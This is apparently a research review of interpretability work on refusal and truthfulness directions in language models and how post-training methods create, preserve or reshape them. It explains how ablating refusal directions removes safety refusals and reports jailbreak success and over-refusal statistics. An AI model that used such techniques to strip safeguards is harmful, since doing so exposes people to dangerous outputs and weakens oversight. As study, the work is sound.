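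The researchers first used the directions as probes to classify statements as true or false. They had six sets of statements, on subjects such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols, and tested the probes on each set after training them on the other five. On Instruct's activations, the base model's probe had an accuracy within 4 percentage points of that of Instruct's own probe on every set, and it was more accurate on three of the six.

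They then tried to change the models' answers. Each prompt asked for a verdict of TRUE or FALSE, and the team added the direction to make a model accept a false statement, or subtracted it to make the model reject a true one. For false statements, they measured the effect as

effect = (new gap − old gap) / (1 − old gap)

where the gap is the probability of answering TRUE minus the probability of answering FALSE. An effect of 0 means that nothing changed, and 1 means that the model became certain the false statement was true. A matching formula covers the opposite change. In Instruct, the base direction had an effect of 0.66 to 0.90 across the six sets, compared with 0.62 to 0.88 for Instruct's own direction. The two never differed by more than 0.04 on the same set. In Mistral 7B, another model family, the largest difference was 0.02.

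The truthfulness and refusal experiments differ in two ways that make them hard to compare directly. In the truthfulness experiment, both models had the same task and saw worked examples of it, so they were doing much the same thing. In the refusal experiment, they had different chat templates and behaved very differently, with one refusing 21% of harmful requests and the other 98%. The truthfulness experiment also only added or subtracted a direction and did not test ablation, which is harder. But the base model's refusal direction transferred poorly even when it was only added. It made Instruct refuse 8% of harmless requests, while Instruct's own direction made it refuse all of them.

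Other work supports the view that some representations survive post-training well. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) reports that measurements of which attention heads carry truthfulness in a base model can be reused for models fine-tuned from it. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025), probes trained on base models could read, from the activations of instruction-tuned models, information that those models refuse to give. The models included Gemma 2 9B, whose base-model refusal direction transfers poorly, as described below.

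The stability may not extend to every kind of truthfulness. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares ordinary falsehoods with sycophantic lying, in which a model says something false to please the user. Probes transferred between the two much better in base models than in chat models, and the directions were also more similar. Post-training may leave a model's representation of plain facts mostly unchanged while changing representations more closely tied to how it treats users. That would fit the refusal result, but no experiment has compared the two kinds of change directly.

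### Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5

Kissane and colleagues found shared refusal directions in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. In an appendix, Du and colleagues tested forward transfer in the same two pairs of models. They describe both transfers as unsuccessful, but their figures for the two pairs are very different.

| Chat model | Harmful requests refused, unmodified | After ablating its own direction | After ablating the base direction | Harmless requests refused after adding its own direction | After adding the base direction |
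|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 1% | 95% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 0% | 87% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 85% | 4% | 13% | 68% | 27% |

Gemma resembles Llama. Ablating the base direction stopped only about a tenth of its refusals. But in Qwen, the same intervention reduced refusals from 85% to 13%, almost as far as ablating the chat model's own direction. Forward transfer therefore passed the harder of the two tests. The Qwen chat model's refusals still depended heavily on something the base model already represented, which is good evidence for reweighting or unchanged reuse.

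Du and colleagues' negative conclusion about Qwen makes more sense for addition. Adding the base direction made the model refuse only 27% of harmless requests, compared with 68% for the model's own direction. It is strange that the base direction does well on ablation but badly on addition, because partial overlap between two directions should weaken addition less than ablation.

The lengths of the vectors could explain this. Ablation uses only a vector's direction, but the effect of addition also depends on its length, and the team added each vector at its original length. If the vector from Qwen's base model is short, it could point almost the right way and still give too small a push. Kissane and colleagues avoided this problem by tuning the strength of their additions. The low figures for adding the base direction in Llama and Gemma may be partly due to short vectors too. This is an inference,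 but adding the base directions again at several strengths would easily test it. Vector length cannot explain the failed ablations.

### How both sets of results can be right

The two studies are compatible mainly because Kissane and colleagues got their positive results by intervening in base models, while Du and colleagues intervened in chat models. In Gemma 2, ablating the chat model's refusal direction in the base model removed nearly all refusals, while ablating the base model's direction in the chat model removed few. The experiments used different prompts, but together they provide direct evidence that a refusal direction can transfer from a chat model to its base model even when transfer the other way fails.

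Du and colleagues describe the refusal direction as transferable backward, from chat model to base model, but not forward. They rely on Kissane and colleagues for the backward half, and that work did not cover Llama 3.1. Researchers would need to ablate the Instruct model's direction in the Llama 3.1 base model to find out whether the asymmetry holds there.

One possible reason that transfer is harder one way than the other, even though the angle is the same, is that the chat model has a much stronger refusal signal, as in the earlier worked example. This could explain the Gemma results, but it remains an inference until someone measures the signal strengths in both models. It would not be enough to explain the Llama results, because the measured cosine there was very low. If that cosine is accurate, ablating the base direction would leave nearly all of Instruct's refusal signal in place,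 whatever its strength.

Differences between the interventions also explain some of the apparent disagreement. Addition is the easier test to pass. Adding the base direction to the Llama SFT model made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, but ablating that direction left its refusal rate on harmful requests at 99%. Researchers could therefore conclude that the base mechanism had survived or that it hadn't, depending on which intervention they used. The ablation result is less informative, though, because the model's refusals also resist ablation of its own direction.

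The base direction was more effective in the SFT model than in the base model, where it produced refusals on 59% of harmless requests. If the same push causes more refusal after training, training has made the model more sensitive to it, as reweighting predicts. In Instruct the figure was 8%, so that model seems to have become less sensitive. Du and colleagues suggest that SFT made the model more likely to refuse, and that the preference optimisation in Instruct's training then reduced this tendency. They did not test this, and comparing their models can't isolate the effect of preference optimisation, because Instruct was not built from the Tülu SFT model and its SFT data came from Meta.

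There is also a more basic possibility. The direction from the Llama base model may not be a refusal direction at all.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate directions

A well-trained chat model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, so a difference in means between the two could reflect harm, refusal or both. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looks for a way to tell harm and refusal apart in the chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.

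They started from the observation that chat models refuse much less often without the template tokens that normally follow the user's instruction. The model has already read the whole request before it reaches these tokens, so they must contribute something other than information about the request. They therefore compared two positions, the last token of the instruction and the last token of the template, just before the reply begins.

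At each position, they computed the average activation for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered. They then looked at the model's mistakes, since these are the cases in which harm and refusal come apart:

- Harmful requests that the model answered
- Harmless requests that the model refused

At the last token of the instruction, the model's mistakes (harmful requests that it answered and harmless requests that it refused) clustered by whether the request was harmful. For example, harmful requests that the model answered were closer to other harmful requests. At the last token of the prompt, the mistakes clustered by whether the model refused, so these same requests were closer to harmless requests that it answered. In a check of neighbouring tokens, only the last token of the instruction reflected harm correctly for both groups in all the models.

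Zhao and colleagues point out another possible explanation for this pattern. A model might answer a harmful request because, by the end of the prompt, it has wrongly judged the request harmless. The later token would then still represent harm, but inaccurately. They had to intervene to rule this out.

Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the last token of the instruction and a refusal direction from the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two was about 0.1, according to their conference slides. Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not show what each direction represented.

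The researchers needed a task in which recognising harm and refusing would produce different words. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, such as one about baking a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", as if the model now judged the request to be harmful, while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, where the model normally answers "Certainly", subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", and so did adding the refusal direction.

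This is good causal evidence that the two directions have different functions, but it leaves some doubt about what the refusal direction does. Answering "No" to a question is different from declining to help, so the direction may promote negative words in general. Zhao and colleagues themselves describe it as directly triggering tokens with the meaning of refusal.

The harmfulness signal was also harder to remove than refusal. It persisted under some jailbreaks and barely changed when Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful requests. They used the signal to build a detector for unsafe requests. On Qwen 2, the detector correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that relied on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe requests.

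Later studies have found a similar separation elsewhere. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between the two directions in the reasoning model GPT-OSS. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a cosine of no more than 0.10 at any layer between the harm direction in a multilingual model and the change in activations that accompanies a refusal.

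Measuring harm at the last token of an instruction can confuse harm with punctuation. If harmful prompts in one dataset end without a full stop and harmless prompts in another end with one, the difference in means will also capture the punctuation. Zhao and colleagues' question about harm partly guards against this, because a direction for full stops should not make a model call baking a cake dangerous.

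### Does the Llama base direction track harm?

Zhao and colleagues only studied chat models, so applying their distinction to Llama's base model is an inference. The argument starts from the base model's low refusal rate. Suppose that an activation contains one component when a request is harmful and another when the model is about to refuse. The method then gives

difference in means = harm component + (refusal rate on harmful − refusal rate on harmless) × refusal component

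Calculated from the refusal rates on the test requests, the multiplier is 0.98 for Instruct. For the base model it is 0.21 − 0.01 = 0.20, because the model doesn't refuse most of the harmful requests. The base direction would then consist mainly of the harm component. If the harm and refusal components were perpendicular and equally long, the base direction's cosine with the refusal component would be about 0.2, and ablating it would leave 96% of the refusal signal. This is close to what happened in both the base model and Instruct.

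The token positions also suggest that the very low cosine may come partly from comparing a harm direction in the base model with a refusal direction in Instruct. Du and colleagues' search chose the last token of the prompt for Instruct, which is where Zhao and colleagues found refusal. For the base model, it chose the fourth token from the end. The base template ends with a line break, the word "Assistant" and a colon, so this token is probably either the last token of the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness, or the one right after it.

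This explanation is probably incomplete. Adding a harmfulness direction made Zhao and colleagues' chat models refuse harmless requests, so a harm direction preserved through chat training should have had the same effect in Instruct. But adding the base direction made Instruct refuse only 8% of harmless requests. The vector may have been too short, or Instruct may represent harm along a different direction from the base model.

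*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) raises another problem for the harm explanation. It measured the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The two were most similar around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular only in much later layers. Du and colleagues took all their Llama directions from layer 11, where harm and refusal should still overlap considerably in Instruct. If the base model represented harm in the same way, its direction should have been fairly similar to Instruct's, and ablating it should have had more effect. The harm explanation therefore seems to work only if the model's representation of harm also changes between the base model and Instruct.

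Gemma is evidence against relying too heavily on token positions, because forward ablation still mostly failed there even though Du and colleagues' search chose the last token and the same layer for both models. The base model's last token may carry more information about harm than about refusal, since base models have had less training with chat templates, but nobody has tested this.

A better base direction would help explain why the original one barely steers Instruct. Researchers could compare harmful requests that the base model refuses with harmful requests that it answers, so that harmfulness largely cancels out. At a refusal rate of 21%, they would need about 610 harmful requests to collect 128 refusals. If ablating the new direction stopped refusals in both the base model and Instruct, the original direction would have failed because it was poorly measured. If ablation worked only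 in the base model, there would be a much stronger case that chat training rebuilt the refusal direction.

Training may also have rotated the activation space. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) fitted a linear map, with an offset, between the activations of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, and used it to convert a refusal vector from one model to the other. The converted vector worked as well as one taken from the receiving model. Fitting such a map between Llama's base and Instruct models would show whether the base direction had stopped working or only needed converting to the Instruct model's coordinates.

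## OLMo 2: refusal measured at each stage of post-training

The work on Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 compared base models with finished chat models. Several stages of training separate the two, and any of them could have changed the refusal direction. To find out which did, researchers need checkpoints from between those stages. The Allen Institute for AI has released such checkpoints for OLMo 2, the generation before Olmo 3.

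In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Andrey Labunets compares five checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model: the base model, the model after SFT, after direct preference optimisation (DPO) and after a first stage of RLVR, and the final Instruct model. DPO trains the model directly on pairs of responses, one marked as better than the other.

Labunets used 60 harmful requests from AdvBench. He computed the refusal direction at every layer of each checkpoint as the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts, measured where the model predicts the first token of its reply. He then ablated each checkpoint's own direction and used WildGuard, a trained classifier model, to identify which replies were refusals.

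| Checkpoint | Harmful requests refused | Effect of ablating its own direction | Cosine with the Instruct direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Few | Negligible | Not similar |
| SFT | Nearly all | Present, but much smaller than at later stages | High |
| DPO | Nearly all | Large | High |
| RLVR1 | Nearly all | Large | High |
| Instruct | Nearly all | Large | 1 by definition |

A working refusal direction is present by the end of SFT. At every layer, the directions from SFT onward point nearly the same way and have similar lengths, so DPO and RLVR seem to have kept the SFT direction. Either unchanged reuse or reweighting would explain this similarity. The comparison doesn't include a transfer test between checkpoints, but one would probably succeed. If the cosine were 0.95, for example, ablating the SFT direction would leave only about 10% of the Instruct model's signal.

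Ablation, however, removed far fewer refusals from the SFT checkpoint than from the three later ones, even though all four had refused nearly everything beforehand. The Llama 3.1 SFT model that Du and colleagues tested, also from the Allen Institute for AI, was similarly resistant to ablation. The later OLMo 2 checkpoints were trained from the SFT one, so the resistance disappeared between SFT and the end of DPO. Since the direction and its length stayed much the same, the later layers may have come to depend on it more, which would be a form of reweighting. This is an inference, and the released checkpoints differ in too many ways to show that DPO's training objective was the cause.

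The base model refused few requests, unlike some other base models, so its ablation result is hard to interpret. As with Llama 3.1, its refusal direction may mostly reflect harmfulness. Labunets accepts that this method may have missed a refusal mechanism in the base model.

The RLVR in OLMo 2 was also quite different from the training that produces a reasoning model. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which reran the developers' RLVR commands, describes rewards for correct answers to two sets of maths problems and for following checkable instructions. The training also penalised the model for drifting from a frozen copy of its starting point, which limited how much it changed. None of this directly rewarded or punished refusals, and OLMo 2 did not learn to write a long chain of thought before each answer. Its refusal direction persisted through a fairly mild form of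 RLVR, which is weak evidence about what happens in reasoning models.

### How the first word of a refusal could create a direction

Labunets also proposes an explanation for where the refusal direction comes from. SFT trains the model on harmful requests paired with written refusals, which makes each token of the refusal more likely. Labunets focuses on the first token because the model predicts it at the position where researchers measure the direction.

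At that position, the last layer holds an activation h. Each token k in the vocabulary has an output vector w_k, and the model scores the token by computing w_k·h. It then converts all the scores into probabilities p_k. If the refusal in the training data begins with token r, the loss on that token is

loss = −log p_r

The change in h that reduces this loss fastest is

push = w_r − Σ p_k w_k

The first term moves the activation towards the output vector of the refusal's first token. The second moves it away from the output vectors of tokens to which the model currently gives high probability. If the model gives "I" a probability of 10% and "Here" 60%, the push is 0.9 w_I − 0.6 w_Here, minus smaller amounts of other vectors. This moves the activation towards "I", which starts a refusal, and away from "Here", which starts a helpful answer.

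If the refusals of a request about explosives and a request about tax fraud both begin with "I", both pushes contain nearly the same multiple of w_I, even though the requests have little in common. Over many examples, this shared part adds up, while the parts specific to each topic partly cancel. Training could therefore produce one direction for refusals on all subjects, even though nothing in the data labels these subjects as related.

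The push towards w_I also shrinks as the model learns. Once the model gives "I" a probability of 99%, only 1% of the original push is left. More training on similar refusals would then change little, which might be one reason the direction stays stable after it appears. However, the derivation covers only SFT, and DPO and RLVR have different training objectives.

The first-token account also doesn't explain why the model refuses some requests and not others. If the same push toward refusal applied to every request, the model would refuse everything, so SFT has to connect the push to signs of harm. These signs could come from pretraining, since Arditi and colleagues found that base models' activations already separate harmful requests from harmless ones. SFT would then supply a direction that turns this existing recognition of harm into a refusal. This would fit well with the separate harmfulness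 and refusal directions that Zhao and colleagues found in chat models.

### Stable rank

The explanation predicts that refusal training moves activations along very few directions. Labunets measures this with stable rank. Put a set of vectors into a matrix, one per row. The matrix has singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, in decreasing order, which measure how much of the vectors' total size lies along each of a series of perpendicular directions. Then

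stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

If all the vectors lie along one line, the stable rank is 1. If they are spread evenly over four perpendicular directions, it is 4. The ordinary rank of a matrix counts every direction present, however faint, but faint directions hardly affect the stable rank.

Labunets first applies this to the training targets. Each refusal becomes a row with a 1 in the column for its first token and 0 everywhere else. No row has a 1 in two columns, so the squared singular values are simply the number of refusals that begin with each token. For N refusals, of which c begin with the most common token, the formula becomes

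stable rank of the targets = N / c

If 90 of 100 refusals share a first token, the stable rank is 100/90, or about 1.1. If four first tokens are equally common, it is 100/25 = 4. Even if the other ten refusals in the first case all began with different tokens, the stable rank would still be about 1.1, although the ordinary rank would be 11. Adding a few unusual refusals to the data therefore barely raises the stable rank, and developers have to make the most common first token less common to raise it much.

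The pushes may differ in stable rank from the targets because they also depend on the model's predictions and on its output vectors, which may be similar for different tokens. The most effective refusal directions in this model come from layers 7 to 10 of 16, so any concentration at the last layer has to propagate back to the middle of the network.

Labunets derives a limit on how much the stable rank can change on the way back, assuming that the same linear map connects two layers for every prompt. If κ is the ratio between the map's largest and smallest stretch, the stable rank can change by a factor of at most κ² in either direction. This limit is too loose to be very useful. One map fitted to the data had a κ of about 15 on the coordinates it covered, which would allow a factor of more than 200. But when Labunets varied the openings on a fixed set of 80 prompts, the pushes' stable rank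 was only 1.9 to 2.5 times as high at layer 7 as at the last layer.

### How well the measurements match

Training changes activations indirectly, through the model's weights, so their actual movement can differ from the push. Labunets measured the actual movement in the Instruct model. For each prompt, Labunets trained the model for one tiny step on the first token of a reply, recorded how the activation moved, and restored the original weights before the next prompt. The prompts came from seven datasets. The replies were the model's own refusals, its replies after ablation, or random English words as a control.

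On average, training on refusals moved activations towards the refusal direction, and training on the other two kinds of reply moved them away from it. This was clear at layer 7 and weaker at the last layer. The measured changes were also about as concentrated as the activations on harmful prompts, taken relative to the harmless average. Both had stable ranks of about 1 to 3, out of a maximum of 60 for 60 prompts.

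The directions matched less closely. At layer 7, the main axis of the changes had an average cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction, ignoring sign. This is far above chance, but ablating one of these directions would leave 69% of a signal along the other. Labunets also compared the variation that remained after subtracting the averages. At the last layer, this variation overlapped more for refusals than for the other replies in every dataset. At layer 7, the overlap was lower and depended more on the prompts than on the kind of reply.

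A more serious problem is that the Instruct model had already learned to refuse. Any training step that makes it more likely to refuse may use the mechanism it already has. The alignment shows that refusal training acts along the existing direction, but not that such training created it. Measuring the same steps in the base model, or partway through SFT, would be more convincing. Single steps also leave out the effects of mixed batches and thousands of accumulated updates, and the measurements cover only the first token of the refusal.

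### Changing how refusals begin

The best evidence for the first-token account comes from experiments that vary how refusals begin. If shared openings concentrate refusal in one direction, more varied openings should spread it across more directions and make it harder to ablate.

Labunets first chose groups of 80 harmful prompts. Within each group, the refusals in the training data began with between 1 and 16 different tokens. In the groups with more varied openings, the activations had a higher stable rank, and ablation was slightly less effective. This is only a correlation, because the groups also contained different prompts.

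The second experiment kept the prompts fixed. Labunets took 40 chemistry questions that the Instruct model normally answers and fine-tuned copies of it to refuse them. The copies differed only in how many different first tokens their refusals used, from 1 to 16, with each token used equally often. Labunets compared the copies at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the questions. The stable rank was higher and ablation removed fewer refusals when the openings were more varied. The largest drop in refusal rate from ablation at any point in training was 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 points with 16.

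This is good evidence that the wording of refusals affects how easily ablation removes them. It is weaker evidence about where the refusal direction comes from in ordinary chat models, because the experiment started with a model that already refused harmful requests and taught it to refuse harmless ones. The effect of ablation also peaked soon after the model learned to refuse and then declined with more training, which the first-token account doesn't obviously predict.

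The account also doesn't explain why OLMo 2's SFT checkpoint resisted ablation. If its refusals had been spread over more directions, it should have had a higher stable rank than the later checkpoints, but the stable ranks were similar. Labunets points out that stable rank measures how concentrated the activations are, not how strongly they affect behaviour.

Safety data seems repetitive enough for the proposed mechanism. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared datasets of unsafe prompts and standard refusals with general instruction data. Pairs of neighbouring tokens were less varied in the safety data, which scored 0.048 on their measure, against 0.205 for the general data. They were studying a different problem, the tendency of models trained on such data to refuse harmless requests.

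In a reasoning model, the refusal comes after the chain of thought, so the loss on the refusal's first word acts at a different position. Even if the account is right about chat models, it leaves open where a reasoning model's refusal direction should be.

### The Olmo 3 checkpoints

Olmo 3 would be a better family for studying the effect of reasoning training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes how the Olmo 3 7B checkpoints are related. The Think models start from the base model, go through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning, and write a chain of thought before answering. The RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The Instruct models start from the Think model's SFT checkpoint and train on about 2.2 million examples without reasoning traces. No study seems to have tracked the refusal direction across the base,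 SFT and reinforcement learning checkpoints of Olmo 3 Think, or of any other reasoning model.

The closest related study, *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo* by Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi, examined harmfulness in 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, from the start of pretraining to the final Instruct model. It did not include the later Think checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they computed the difference in means between Alpaca prompts and harmful prompts in seven categories, such as violence, financial crime and hate speech. The largest single shift in these directions came between the base model and SFT. They then stayed similar through DPO and the final model, much as the refusal direction did in OLMo 2.

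The Instruct branch starts from a Think checkpoint, so the shift from the base model to the SFT model probably includes two rounds of SFT, the first with reasoning traces and the second without. The study can't separate their effects.

Pace and colleagues also added directions from earlier checkpoints to the Instruct model. Those from late in pretraining changed its refusal rate modestly in the expected sense, while those from SFT onwards had a much larger effect. The modest effect resembles the weak forward transfer in Llama 3.1, and it suggests that SFT builds on something already present late in pretraining. Subtracting a direction reduced refusals only slightly, even when adding it made the model refuse almost everything. The team takes this as a sign that harmfulness is only one input to refusal.

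Pace and colleagues also tested the directions on prompts similar to those used to compute them. The directions separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly even near the start of pretraining, before the model could have learned what harm is. Differences in vocabulary were probably enough to tell the prompts apart. When the harmful and harmless prompts had matching structure, accuracy on the untrained model was close to chance. A probe that works on a base model is therefore poor evidence that the model represents harm, unless the prompts are carefully matched.

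The available evidence on the Think models is about their behaviour. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested twelve Olmo 3 7B checkpoints on two sets of harmful requests. They used a judge model to classify whether each final answer gave real help with the request.

| Olmo 3 7B checkpoint | Harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench | Harmful compliance on AILuminate |
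|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| RL-Zero, trained on maths | 35.1% | 39.2% |

In both branches, most of the drop in harmful compliance came by the end of SFT. In the Think branch, the later stages lowered the rate on one benchmark and raised it on the other, each by less than two points, so long-thinking reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily destroy refusal. The Think models comply more often than the Instruct models, but thinking itself may not be the reason, because the two branches had different training data.

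The RL-Zero models were trained from the base model without SFT, so they are useful for isolating the effect of reinforcement learning. Training on maths left the rate of harmful compliance close to the base model's, while other rewards had larger effects. On SORRY-Bench, the rate was 55.7% for the model trained on general tasks and 10.3% for the one trained on following instructions. A low rate doesn't necessarily mean that the model refuses, because a useless answer to a harmful request also counts as safe.

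Latif and colleagues found that DPO raised harmful compliance in both the Instruct and Think branches. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues also report that training on Olmo 3's preference data made models easier to jailbreak than they were after SFT. This effect may depend on earlier training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) applies identical SFT and DPO to models that differ only in the last part of their pretraining data, and attributes differences in how DPO affects them to that data.

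DPO can also make refusals more robust in some respects. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) tested Olmo 3.1 32B with prompts that included examples of an assistant helping with harmless requests. After SFT, adding more of these examples made the model more likely to comply with a harmful request. After DPO, the number of examples no longer had a significant effect, and the same was true after RLVR.

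In these models, DPO seems to alter refusal more than the RLVR that follows it. The same was true of OLMo 2, where the effect of ablation grew between SFT and DPO and then stayed large. Whether the two changes share a cause is unknown, because the Olmo 3.1 experiment did not measure the model's activations.

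## Three ways of teaching refusal to the same base models

OLMo's released checkpoints can't isolate the effect of any one training method on the refusal direction, so Nguyen, Dras and Naseem trained their own models. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, they fine-tuned each of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B in three ways and compared how the nine resulting models refuse.

### The training methods

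In plain SFT, the models learned to imitate responses to 16,000 harmless prompts from Alpaca and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset whose answers human annotators labelled as safe or harmful.

Reasoning SFT used the same prompts but added a chain of thought before each answer, explaining why the request is safe or harmful. The dataset comes from *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-4o to write the chains. The model is still trained by imitation, but it now has to predict the reasoning as well as the answer.

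ORPO, short for odds ratio preference optimisation, learns from pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, designed it to fix a weakness of SFT, which makes good responses more likely but has no penalty for bad ones. When they fine-tuned a small model on preferred responses alone, the rejected responses became more likely too. ORPO therefore adds a penalty:

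loss = SFT loss on the preferred response + λ × log(1 + odds(rejected) / odds(preferred))

The odds of a response are P / (1 − P), where P is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the response's tokens. If P is 0.6 for a refusal and 0.5 for a harmful answer, the odds are 1.5 and 1, and the penalty is log(1 + 1/1.5) = 0.51. If training lowers P for the harmful answer to 0.2, its odds fall to 0.25 and the penalty falls to 0.15. Nguyen and colleagues set λ, the weight of the penalty, to 0.1. Unlike DPO, ORPO doesn't need a frozen reference copy of the model or a separate SFT stage, so it can start directly from a base model.

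Plain and reasoning SFT are fairly well matched, although the reasoning chains also give the model more text to learn from, written by a stronger model. ORPO's data differed more. ORPO needs rejected responses, so the researchers matched the 4,000 BeaverTails prompts to the original dataset and obtained 11,179 training pairs. These seem to include no Alpaca prompts, whereas four-fifths of the SFT data was ordinary instructions. Any difference between ORPO and SFT could therefore come from the data as well as the objective.

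Qwen3 8B may also have differed from the other two models in its earlier training. Nguyen and colleagues describe all three as base models, but they also call Qwen3 8B a reasoning model, and they turned its thinking mode on for reasoning SFT and off for the other two methods. This suggests that they started with the finished release rather than a model trained only to predict text. If so, Qwen3 8B had already learned to refuse before the experiment began.

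### Harmful compliance and over-refusal

The researchers measured harmful compliance on 420 prompts from StrongREJECT and 2,000 from WildJailbreak, two collections of harmful requests. All the WildJailbreak prompts were adversarial, while StrongREJECT also included direct requests. They used Llama Guard 3 to judge the replies. To measure over-refusal, they looked for typical refusal phrases in replies to the 250 safe prompts in XSTest.

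| Model | Training | Harmful compliance on StrongREJECT | Harmful compliance on WildJailbreak | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 65.5% | 55.5% | 6.0% |
| | SFT | 34.3% | 47.8% | 59.6% |
| | Reasoning SFT | 6.7% | 45.3% | 42.8% |
| | ORPO | 1.2% | 21.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 72.1% | 59.1% | 0.4% |
| | SFT | 31.0% | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| | Reasoning SFT | 7.9% | 38.6% | 0.8% |
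| | ORPO | 0.0% | 3.4% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 33.3% | 51.2% | 17.2% |
| | SFT | 7.4% | 35.3% | 62.4% |
| | Reasoning SFT | 4.3% | 36.6% | 24.0% |
| | ORPO | 3.8% | 18.8% | 32.0% |

On StrongREJECT, reasoning SFT reduced harmful compliance far more than plain SFT in Llama and Gemma. In Qwen, the confidence intervals for the three methods overlap. The reasoning chains helped much less on WildJailbreak, making little difference in Llama and none in Qwen. Reasoning SFT also led to less over-refusal than plain SFT in all three models, and almost eliminated it in Gemma.

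ORPO had the lowest harmful compliance throughout, but in Llama this may partly be because the model was damaged, since a model that writes poor answers will also write fewer harmful ones. The ORPO version of Llama scored 28.5% on 200 MMLU questions, compared with 35.5% after plain SFT and the 25% expected from guessing.

Hu and colleagues had found a similar benefit from reasoning chains in their own models. Averaged over direct requests and a range of jailbreaks, harmful compliance in Llama 3.1 8B was 9.2% after ordinary safety SFT and 5.4% after safety SFT with chains. In Mistral 7B, the rates were 30.2% and 6.6%. Adding DPO lowered them further, to 1.0% in Llama and 3.8% in Mistral. General reasoning skill does not seem to be enough, since two versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning did significantly worse on the same safety tests.

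In about 15% of the failures that Hu and colleagues examined after reasoning SFT, either sound reasoning led to an unsafe answer or faulty reasoning led to a safe one. They responded with a version of DPO that scores the reasoning and the answer separately and puts more weight on whichever differs more in harmfulness between the preferred and rejected responses. In Llama 2 7B, this lowered average harmful compliance to 3.4%, compared with 9.1% for standard DPO. These models also remained safe when the researchers induced them to skip the reasoning, so their refusals can't depend entirely on writing it out.

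### How the directions differ

Nguyen and colleagues computed a difference in means at every layer, using 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. All three methods moved the refusal direction away from the base model's, and the three resulting directions also differed from one another. In all three model families, the SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than either was to the reasoning SFT direction.

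The directions were most alike in Gemma. All three partly converged in layers 13 to 21. The cosine between SFT and ORPO then fell slowly from 0.8 to 0.72. At those values, ablating one direction would leave 36% to 48% of a signal along the other. In Qwen, only SFT and ORPO converged in the middle layers, and in Llama the convergence was weakest. Sampling noise can't explain most of these gaps. When the researchers recomputed the directions from random resamples of the prompts, the cosines stayed above 0.9, except in the early and middle layers of the trained Qwen models, where they were 0.7 to 0.8.

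SFT and ORPO are expected to resemble each other, because ORPO's loss includes the SFT loss. Both train the model to begin a refusal straight after the prompt, whereas in reasoning SFT a chain of thought usually comes first. If the researchers measured the direction at the end of the prompt, they may have missed a refusal signal that had relocated to the chain of thought or the start of the answer.

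The Llama results are some evidence against this explanation. In the sample outputs, its reasoning SFT version refused a direct harmful request without any visible reasoning first, yet its direction was still further from the other two. A few sample outputs can't settle the question, but extracting the direction again at the start of the final answer might.

The researchers also measured how strongly each layer separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Activations generally grow from layer to layer, so they divided by their average length:

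relative signal = length of mean(harmful) − mean(harmless) / average length of the activations

In Llama and Qwen, this signal peaked after SFT and ORPO and then declined. The researchers place the peaks in the middle layers, although they ran from layer 22 to 27 of 32 in Llama and from layer 22 to 30 of 36 in Qwen. After reasoning SFT, the signal rose gradually through the network without a sharp peak. In Gemma, by contrast, the ORPO signal was strongest in the late layers, and the reasoning SFT signal had two separate peaks. The gradual rise was therefore found in two model families and is not a general effect of reasoning chains.

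### Activation patching

A strong signal in a layer does not mean that the layer affects the answer. To test this, the researchers used activation patching. They ran a model on a harmless prompt and saved its activations. Then they ran it on a harmful prompt, replaced the activation at one layer with the saved one, and let the remaining layers finish the computation. They scored the output by how much the model favoured a refusal token over a compliance token:

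effect = (patched score − harmful score) / (harmless score − harmful score)

If the score is 4 on the harmful prompt and −4 on the harmless one, a patch that lowers it from 4 to 2 has an effect of (2 − 4)/(−4 − 4) = 0.25. An effect of 1 means that the model responds as if the prompt were harmless. A negative effect means that the patch strengthens refusal, so the original activation was weakening refusal.

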